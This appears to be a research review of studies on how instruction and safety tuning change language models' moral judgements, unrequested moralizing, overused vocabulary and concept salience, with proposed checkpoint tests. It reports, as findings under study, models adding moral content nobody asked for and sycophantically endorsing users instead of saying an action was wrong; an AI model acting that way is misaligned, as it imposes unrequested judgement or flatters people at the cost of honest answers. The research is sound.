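In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 one-sentence scenarios from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). A nationally representative US sample had rated the same scenarios for a study published in 2015. On average, the models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, but milder about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. A general tendency to moralize would have made them harsher about all six.

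The survey also included harmless breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models rated these at about 0, and only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. These are the scenarios where over-extension should appear, so the low ratings are evidence against it for most of the models.

The study provides less evidence about safety training. It includes no base models, and Kirgis can't tell which training stage produced the differences. Larger and more capable models from the same company were usually further from the human ratings, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

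### Judgements that nobody asks for

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, come closer to measuring unrequested moral content. They asked 12 tuned models to revise, rewrite or continue about 21,000 tweets, Reddit posts and news texts. Human annotators had labeled half of these texts as having moral content and half as having none. A classifier scored the original texts and the models' outputs for the five moral foundations.

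When the models revised or rewrote a text, the average moral score changed by only −0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. When they continued a text, it rose by 0.22 to 0.45. The models also tended to add moral content when they continued non-moral texts, mostly about authority and loyalty. In another condition, the models were told to emphasise any moral dimension in the text and to return the text unchanged if it had none, but they still added a lot of moral content to neutral texts.

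The continuations are weaker evidence than they seem. The team kept only non-moral texts that the classifier had scored as non-moral. The classifier can mislabel new text as moral, so the scores would have risen somewhat even if the models had added nothing moral. A news story about an election may also continue naturally into a dispute about authority. Continuations by people, or by the matching base models, would show how much of the increase is normal.

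Four of the 12 models were "abliterated", meaning altered to disable refusals. The increase for continuations was 0.388 in Qwen2.5 and 0.223 in its abliterated version, but it was almost the same in both versions of Llama 3.1 (0.386 and 0.392). So the mechanism that makes these models refuse isn't reliably the one that makes them add moral content.

Other research has found the opposite of moralizing. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) counts moral endorsement of the user as one of five ways in which models protect a user's self-image. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models often didn't tell a user that an action was wrong, even when they judged it wrong in a separate evaluation. Counting moral comments in replies would therefore underestimate how much a model treats as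 moral.

Nobody appears to have counted unrequested moral comments in replies from matched checkpoints. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) provides a manual for annotating moralizing in several kinds of text, which could be used for this. It also tests models as annotators by having them identify the components of a moralization before deciding whether the text contains one. Because people disagree about what counts as moralizing, it compares the agreement between models and people with the agreement among people. A team could apply this scheme to replies from an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it, using prompts on topics from tax forms to infidelity. People would first rate how much each prompt calls for moral comment. If DPO adds comments mainly where the ratings are low, as they should be for tax forms, it has made the model moralize.

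### Moral foundations before and after tuning

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied the internals of the base and instruct versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used GPT-5-mini to expand a published set of one-sentence vignettes, like those in Kirgis's survey, to 1,325. Each vignette describes someone violating a moral foundation or merely breaking a social convention. For each foundation and layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the convention vignettes to the foundation's vignettes.

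They then projected Reddit posts onto these directions. Human annotators had already labelled the posts by foundation, and the team had not used them to build the directions. For each foundation, let $A$ be the positions of posts about it and $B$ the positions of comparison posts. The team measured their separation as

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the positions in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. The denominator is the standard deviation within the groups, so that models with larger activations don't automatically get larger scores. If the two distributions have the same shape, the score is the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

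In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a random post about the foundation would score above a random comparison post 55% of the time at the lowest separation and 69% at the highest. Base models already distinguish moral text from other text along these directions, though the groups overlap heavily. The separation figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction.

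Tuning changed the separation differently in different models:

| Model | Change from base to instruct |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-30B | mostly small decreases |

Yu and colleagues measured these changes at the base model's best layer. This favours the base model, because part of any peak is luck, so a decrease is less surprising than an increase. But the decreases in Qwen2.5 are probably not just an artefact of this choice, because its instruct versions mostly had lower or similar peaks even at their own best layers.

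To check whether the models use these directions, the team added each one to a model's activations, or subtracted it, and scored the model's answers to a moral questionnaire. The vector was up to 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is only limited evidence that the models use the directions, because the team searched all the layers for the one with the strongest positive response. A small push usually has a roughly linear effect, so even a random direction might pass in one of several dozen layers. The responses followed the same pattern as the separations. Tuning made Llama-3.1-8B about 3.5 times as responsive to the directions and the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

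Separation is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within each group, so it can fall or stay the same when a model starts treating ordinary posts as more moral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts about care average 2 on the care direction, comparison posts average 0, and the standard deviation within each group is 4. The separation is then 0.5. If tuning raises the comparison posts' average to 1, the separation falls to 0.25. If tuning raises all the posts by 1, the separation stays at 0.5.

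The increase for Care in Llama is most easily read as a sharper distinction between care and everything else. The decreases in Qwen might come from over-extension or from a weaker response to moral content. Publishing each group's average position, as well as the gap between them, would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to know which posts served as the comparison, because the paper describes them as non-moral in one place and as all posts without the foundation's label in another.

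These results count against the idea that safety training generally makes models moralize, because moral representations shifted in opposite directions in Llama and Qwen. One company's safety data could still make its models moralize, since companies use different training recipes and the comparison covers all of post-training. Saha and colleagues found that normative concepts shifted more than factual ones, but their measure doesn't show whether a concept became more or less moral.

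### Moral content in judgements about grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested something closer to over-extension. They wrote 17 sentences about good, neutral and bad actions and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but in most of the open-weight models the two were correlated, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors.

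The moral content of a scene also affected how valuable many models rated a watch or clock in the background. When the researchers reversed the moral component of Qwen's activations, the correlation between its ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral information had evidently been interfering with the ratings.

But safety training did not create this overlap. In the three models the researchers checked, moral value overlapped with grammar and price in both the base and instruct versions. Cho and colleagues suspect that post-training reinforces the overlap, but finding it in both versions doesn't show whether it grew. The large closed models, which have also had extensive safety training, didn't show the effect for grammar. Asking the models to reason step by step before rating mostly removed it elsewhere.

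### Ratings, vignettes and word lists

Researchers have three main ways to decide what counts as moral:

| | Morality ratings | Vignettes | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | how strongly a noun relates to morality or rules | how wrong an event is | whether a word belongs on the list |
| Degrees of moral content | yes | yes | usually not |
| Separates good from bad | no | covers only violations | yes |
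| Identifies the foundation | no | yes | yes |
| Most useful for testing | over-extension | moral judgements | vocabulary |

Word lists are convenient but miss context, such as whether *fair* describes a trial or someone's hair. Greco and colleagues compared automatic scores with human labels on 80,700 texts that had moral content. Two word-list methods matched the labels for only 1.5% and 5.9% of the texts, while two trained classifiers each matched about 13%. Researchers would therefore need to check even the classifiers by hand before using them to count moralizing.

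Vignettes supply context, but it's hard to tell which part of a sentence a model responds to. They also tend to be based on one theory, moral foundations theory, and the models' activations don't divide into the categories it predicts. In all 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied, the activations for posts about loyalty and authority were barely separable, so a study that reports those foundations separately may be measuring the same thing twice.

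A model's own word associations are not a good substitute for ratings. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) collected associations from people and three models for several sets of words, including moral ones. The human associations predicted valence and concreteness ratings better than any model's did.

Morality ratings are useful for studying over-extension because they cover words with almost no moral content. If a model starts to apply moral concepts too broadly, its treatment of these words should change most. Vignettes about wrongdoing and lists of moral words include few such cases.

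### A test for over-extension

The test uses the 750 nouns with morality ratings from Troche and colleagues. In each checkpoint, the team takes half of the nouns and finds the direction in activation space that best predicts their ratings. It has to refit the direction in the later checkpoint because tuning may have rotated it. But if the team also uses each checkpoint's own fit to convert positions into predicted ratings, it will hide the effect it is looking for, because the predictions will have the same average as the human ratings in both checkpoints, even if tuning has moved every barely moral word towards the moral end.

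Anchor words that the team leaves out of the fit can set the scale instead. Let $p_i$ be word $i$'s position along the direction, $p_{\text{low}}$ the average position of the nouns that people rate least moral, such as *lizard*, and $p_{\text{high}}$ the average position of the most moral ones, such as *trust*. Then

$$m_i = \frac{p_i - p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}, \qquad G_i = m_i^{\text{post}} - m_i^{\text{pre}}.$$

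A word's $m_i$ is 0 if it is level with the low anchors and 1 if it is level with the high anchors. $G_i$ is how far the word moved along this scale during tuning. Over-extension predicts that $G_i$ will be largest for words that people rate as barely moral, just above the low anchors, and will shrink towards zero for strongly moral words. The scale can't detect a shift that moves every word equally, including *lizard*. To detect such a shift, the team would measure movement along the earlier checkpoint's direction and look at the regression's intercept.

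Morality and emotion ratings overlap, so a direction that predicts morality will also partly follow emotion, which can produce a false result. The numbers in the table are invented. Each word's position before tuning is the sum of a moral part and an emotional part.

| | Moral part | Emotional part | $m_i$ before | $m_i$ if the emotional part doubles | $m_i$ after over-extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
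| *lizard* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *schedule* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| *earthquake* | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| *trust* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If tuning only makes the model respond more strongly to emotion, an emotional but barely moral word like *earthquake* still moves towards the moral end. A team whose barely moral words were mostly emotional would then wrongly report over-extension, meaning that the model treats more things as moral. The team could tell the two effects apart by including unemotional words like *schedule*, which move towards the moral end only if there is over-extension.

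Virtues and crimes both get high morality ratings, so holding valence constant means comparing words that are equally far from neutral. A linear term for valence can't capture that distance, so the regression needs the squared term from the earlier design, and preferably arousal as well. The team should also fit the moral direction with nouns matched for emotion.

Yu and colleagues checked their moral vignettes with software that scores the sentiment of words, and found no general negative shift. But the loyalty vignettes scored as positive on average, although they describe disloyalty. The software was probably responding to cheerful words in descriptions of bad behaviour, so researchers who rely on its scores can easily miss how unpleasant the events are.

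Cho and colleagues controlled for valence more carefully. In their original sentences, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of morality and valence had a correlation of 1.00. They wrote new sentences that combined good fortune with bad behaviour and the reverse. In one, a market trader sells out by noon and then keeps an old man's accidental overpayment. The new sentences lowered the correlation to 0.57 in the grammar set. On these sentences, holding valence constant reduced the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's morality and grammar ratings from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still significant. Nobody can change how emotional a noun is, so a team could write similar sentences for the over-extension test and have people rate them.

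The analysis also needs to control for mind attribution, because instruction tuning moved it away from refusal in Llama-3-8B and moral words often involve people. If barely moral words still gain the most after these adjustments, and gain more in the run with safety comparisons than in the run without them, that would be direct evidence that safety training makes a model represent more concepts as moral.

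## Which concepts come to mind more readily after tuning, and are they more abstract?

No published evidence shows that tuning makes abstract concepts in general come to mind more readily. Some studies count words before and after tuning but don't use concreteness ratings, and others use the ratings but test only tuned models. Tuning might still have this effect, since chatbots overuse words such as *delve*, *intricate* and *realm*, few of which name anything a person could see or touch. But in the best-documented case of a concept losing salience, the more concrete reading of an ambiguous word became more salient.

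### Three measures of salience

The easiest measure is word frequency in free output. Both checkpoints write in response to the same prompts, and the team counts every word. If word $i$ occurs $c_i$ times in $N$ words, its change is

$$F_i = \log\frac{(c_i^{\text{post}}+0.5)/N^{\text{post}}}{(c_i^{\text{pre}}+0.5)/N^{\text{pre}}}.$$

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula defined for words that one checkpoint never used. A common word that doubles in frequency has an $F_i$ of about 0.69.

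A free-association task gives the model a cue word and asks for the first words that come to mind. The team gives both checkpoints the same cues, counts how often each word appears as a response to any cue, and applies the same formula. The results depend less on writing style than free output does, but a base model may not follow the instructions.

Activations can reveal a concept that the model never mentions. The team writes prompts that can be read as being about the concept or not, such as sentences with an ambiguous word, and measures how far the activations lie along the concept's direction. The team finds this direction separately in each checkpoint and scales the measurement so that texts clearly about the concept average 1.

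The team can use the change in any of these measures as the outcome in the earlier regression, leaving out the interaction terms for simplicity. If abstract concepts gain salience, the concreteness coefficient $b_3$ is negative. If pleasant or moral concepts gain salience, the coefficient for valence ($b_1$) or morality ($b_4$) is positive. With word counts, a $b_3$ of −0.10 would mean that the count for a word one standard deviation more abstract than average rose by about 10% relative to the count for an average word.

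Word frequencies and association counts are shares of a fixed total, so some words can rise only if others fall. The intercept therefore means little for these two measures. Activations don't have this constraint, so all concepts could become more active at once.

### Words that tuned models overuse

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word frequencies in Llama 3.2-3B Base and Instruct. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widespread, and had the models continue them. They used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and comments from the continuations. They then labelled each word's part of speech, so that *run* as a noun and as a verb counted separately, and tested which words the instruct model used more often than the base model.

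The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. *Underscore*, for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, and *nuanced* from 0.6 to 51.4. The instruct model also used all but one of these 814 words more often than the human authors had in the second halves of their abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier research had listed as overused by chatbots, 28 were among those that rose. Much of the overuse therefore seems to arise after pretraining, at least in this model.

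The comparison can't show which training stage caused the overuse. Juzek and Ward consider learning from human feedback the most plausible source because they know of no evidence that the other stages cause overuse, but the instruct model had also gone through SFT. The base model may not be a clean baseline either. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models may have trained on text from other language models, in which case they could already overuse these words. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example.

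The largest percentage increases are also unreliable. Of the 19 words in the published table of these increases, 14 appeared only 0.6 times per million in the base model's output, which is one or two occurrences. When a count is 1, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, so a regression should give such words less weight.

Juzek and Ward don't report concreteness ratings, but the instructions Brysbaert and colleagues gave their raters suggest a rough test, which is whether a word can be explained by pointing at something. *Crucial*, *pivotal*, *potential* and *noteworthy*, all on the list of 32, would be hard to explain that way. In the Llama results, *nuanced*, *reliance* and *generalizability* look equally abstract, while *radar* and *flake* look concrete. *Radar* rose because several of the abstracts were about radar and the instruct model kept to the topic better.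 *Theanine*, a compound found in tea, may have risen for the same reason.

This pattern fits the idea that tuning favours abstract words, but it is only an illustration. Scientific prose is full of abstract words, so many of the words that became less common may be abstract too. Researchers also compiled the list of 32 by looking for suspicious vocabulary, which would tend to exclude words like *radar*. Testing the idea would require ratings for all the words, including those that declined.

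A word can also become more frequent without its concept becoming more salient. If a model writes *underscore* where it used to write *show*, it is expressing much the same idea in a different register. Counting near-synonyms together would help, since a concept has become more salient only if the group as a whole is used more often.

### Whether raters prefer these words

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like the kind of word that had become more frequent. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They removed any that contained notorious words such as *realm* and scored each of the rest by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000. They then selected 30 pairs of similar length, with high-scoring versions averaging 7.2 and low-scoring ones 1.7.

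The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After careless participants were excluded, the rest made 4,039 choices and picked the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. The researchers report this as highly significant and conclude that human feedback probably contributes to the overuse.

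The evidence for this preference is weaker than reported. The main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made about 20 and each pair received about 135. A further analysis allowed for differences between pairs and participants, but its reported $z$ of 33.2 compares 52.4% with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above chance ($p \approx 0.13$).

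*Nuanced*, the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit the explanation well. A single use adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring versions. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained *nuanced*, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have recognised the word as typical of AI, as Juzek and Ward suggest, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

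### Features that preference optimization promotes

Preference tuning may mostly affect how a text looks. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) left the weights of two Gemma 2 instruct models unchanged and used SimPO to train a small add-on that turns features from a sparse autoencoder up or down at one layer. The add-on can act only through labelled features, so researchers can see which kinds it relies on.

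The team had a language model sort the features into categories by their descriptions. The style category covered formatting, lists and punctuation, and another covered honesty, safety and ethics. For each category, the table shows its share of active features before and after training, and how much of the improvement in training loss disappeared when the team disabled the add-on's control of that category.

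| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style features, share of active features | 19% to 50% | 12% to 42% |
| Honesty and safety features, share of active features | 23% to 13% | 19% to 9% |
| Improvement lost without control of style features | 58% | 21% |
| Improvement lost without control of honesty and safety features | 1% | 6% |

The share of honesty and safety features falls when style features multiply, so a smaller share doesn't mean that the add-on suppressed those concepts. It may have left most of those features unchanged. The losses in the lower rows are better evidence that style mattered more, particularly in the smaller model.

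Even so, this was an unusual form of tuning, and the add-on damaged both models. The 9B model's score on a mathematics test fell from 76% to 0%, and its win rate in a test of open-ended answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. Ordinary preference tuning may not promote style nearly as strongly. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new add-on that couldn't use style features, the 9B model's loss was almost as low (2.62, compared with 2.46), so those features weren't necessary for fitting the preferences. The 2B model did much worse without them. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe the effect of further preference training.

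Preferences concern content too. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature for privacy, respect and responsible communication and another for calculation and programming, both of which rise with human preference. These are selected examples, so they don't show how much ethical content matters compared with style.

A feature for em dashes has no concreteness rating, so a regression on rated words would miss it. For features that respond to meaning, a team could average the ratings of the words that activate each one. The ten features that the add-on amplified most in the 9B model include ones for medical statistics, proper nouns and software licences, and the ten show no obvious lean towards abstract subjects.

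### Free associations

The largest collection of English free associations, the Small World of Words, has 12,282 cues. For each cue, 100 people gave the first three words that came to mind. For *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the same cues to Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku 100 times each. After cleaning, the data contained 116,640 different responses from humans, 105,367 from Llama, 41,369 from Mistral and 15,275 from Haiku. These totals include nonsense, such as *input* and *output* as responses to unrelated cues, so variety alone doesn't show that associations are human-like.

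*From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares models' word associations with their internal activations, a comparison that would be useful in a checkpoint study. The researchers prompted models to list five words in order of how quickly they come to mind, and ran the prompt 126 times per cue to collect nearly 25 million usable associations. The prompt also lists nine rules, which a base model would be unlikely to follow.

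In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) used the ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues to study how concrete such responses are. They gave three models 490 of the human cues and divided the concreteness rating of each first response by that of its cue. A ratio above 1 means the response is more concrete than the cue.

| | Average concreteness ratio | Different first responses per cue |
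|---|---|---|
| People | 1.14 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.18 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.05 | 1.4 |

The models' responses were about as concrete as people's. Differences between the four groups explained only 0.3% of the variance in the ratios, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, barely affected concreteness. Both people and models tended to respond to abstract cues with more concrete words, though this tendency was stronger in people. The groups differed more clearly in word frequency, so a study of concreteness needs to control for it. People's responses were on average about as common as the cues, while Qwen's were nearly five times as common.

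Qwen's responses vary little, which complicates the comparison. For *beach*, 47% of people answered *sand*, but Qwen always did. The averages in the table count each distinct response to a cue once, so *sand* has the same weight for people as a response that only one person gave. Weighting responses by how often each occurred would better measure what comes to mind most readily. Using the difference in concreteness instead of the ratio would also help, because on a scale from 1 to 5, a response to a very concrete cue can't have a ratio much above 1.

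Both association studies tested only tuned models, so their results can't isolate the effect of tuning. Only Qwen tends to give more abstract responses than people, which might suggest that tuning doesn't strongly favour abstract concepts. But the base models could have been more concrete than people, in which case comparing the tuned models with people would not reveal a real shift.

The examples in the prompt could bias a comparison of base and tuned models on such a task. The prompt that Abramski and colleagues used has one worked example, in which *sea* leads to *water*, *beach* and *sun*. In the property-listing experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues, the choice of examples affected base models about twice as much as tuned ones. A concrete example could therefore make the base model's answers more concrete than the tuned model's, and researchers might mistake this for a shift towards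 abstract concepts during tuning. Using both abstract and concrete examples would reveal this bias.

The tuned models in those experiments also mentioned internal states less often than the base models, which, if anything, suggests that tuning does not make abstract concepts in general come to mind more readily.

### A concept that became less salient

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 on racial stereotypes. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how strongly it agreed that, for example, *black* is related to *revolver*. In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair *black* and *white* with words such as *wallet* and *revolver*, without mentioning race.

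In the 70-billion-parameter model, explicit bias fell from 49.6% of responses in the base version to 8.1% in the instruct version. Implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, while random pairing would give 50%. When names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake* replaced the colour words, the instruct model gave biased pairings only 38.5% of the time.

The researchers tested how the 8-billion-parameter models interpreted *black* and *white*. They took the activation for one of these words in an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour. The score was the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". It was −0.02 for the base model, which favoured neither meaning, and 0.19 for the instruct model, which favoured colour. With names, the instruct model's score was −0.35, so it could still represent race when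 the context made it clear, but it did so less readily when the word was ambiguous.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent race before its safety training can suppress a stereotype. To test this, they replaced the activations for *black* and *white* with ones from a phrase that was clearly about race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial reduced bias further, to 42.4%. That result is harder to interpret because an example of the training text describes racial disparities in the workplace, and such text could teach the model about fairness as well as the meaning of *black*.

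The implicit pairings are also debatable as evidence of racial bias. English has many negative associations with the colour black, and a model that reads *black* as a colour may reproduce them. The researchers count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly see it as racial, regardless of what the model represents. Their explanation also fits the smaller model less well, since its instruct version still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts.

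The evidence that race became less salient is stronger than the evidence for why the bias increased, though the comparison covers all of post-training rather than safety training alone. The drop in race's salience is also a counterexample to any simple rule that tuning favours abstract concepts, because the reading that gained was colour, which people can see, and race is a social category.

A norm with one rating per spelling would miss this shift, because *black* has the same concreteness score before and after tuning. The Glasgow norms rate a word's different meanings separately, which suggests a better test. Researchers could choose words with one concrete and one abstract meaning, put them in sentences that allow either, and measure which meaning each checkpoint activates more strongly.

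### Similarity judgements for objects and emotions

Whether abstract concepts come to mind more readily after tuning is a separate question from whether the model arranges them more as people do. Studdiford and colleagues, whose map of 128 objects appeared earlier, repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words such as *dread* and *alienation*. Instruction-tuned models matched human similarity judgements better for both sets. After allowing for model size and other properties, the share of the human map that a model's map explained was 0.135 higher with instruction tuning for objects and 0.235 higher for emotions.

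The larger figure for emotions is only weak evidence that tuning helps more with abstract concepts. It differs from the figure for objects by about 1.9 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which they may not be because they come from the same models. Emotion words also differ from object words in valence and arousal, not just concreteness. As with the objects, some of the improvement may come from the tuned models following instructions better.

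The comparison between training stages covers only objects. The improvement from SFT to DPO ranged from 0.010 to 0.081 across four pairs of checkpoints. The figures for the Llama base model are less reliable. Its listed score of 0.358 matches the finished Tülu 3 model's score in the full ranking, so the base row is probably mislabeled.

### A test with paired checkpoints

The materials for a direct test are available. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, along with Dolci, the preference data it used to train the model. Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs, according to the interpretability company Goodfire.

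A team could begin with the data alone, comparing how often each rated word occurs in preferred and rejected responses after adjusting for the responses' length and topic. If abstract words are no more common in the preferred responses, a large shift towards abstract concepts during DPO would be surprising. If they are more common, the team could check whether the same words gain most between the SFT and DPO checkpoints.

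It would then apply all three measures to those checkpoints, with prompts on subjects from cooking to law. If the concreteness coefficient were negative only for word frequency, the model would probably have adopted a more formal style. If the model also gave abstract words more often as associations, and abstract concepts became more active in prompts that neither require them nor rule them out, a change in salience would be the better explanation.

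Even that would not show that safety training caused the change. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests, so the DPO stage as a whole is a poor stand-in for safety training. The team would still need to do the control run without safety comparisons and test whether the concreteness coefficient differs.
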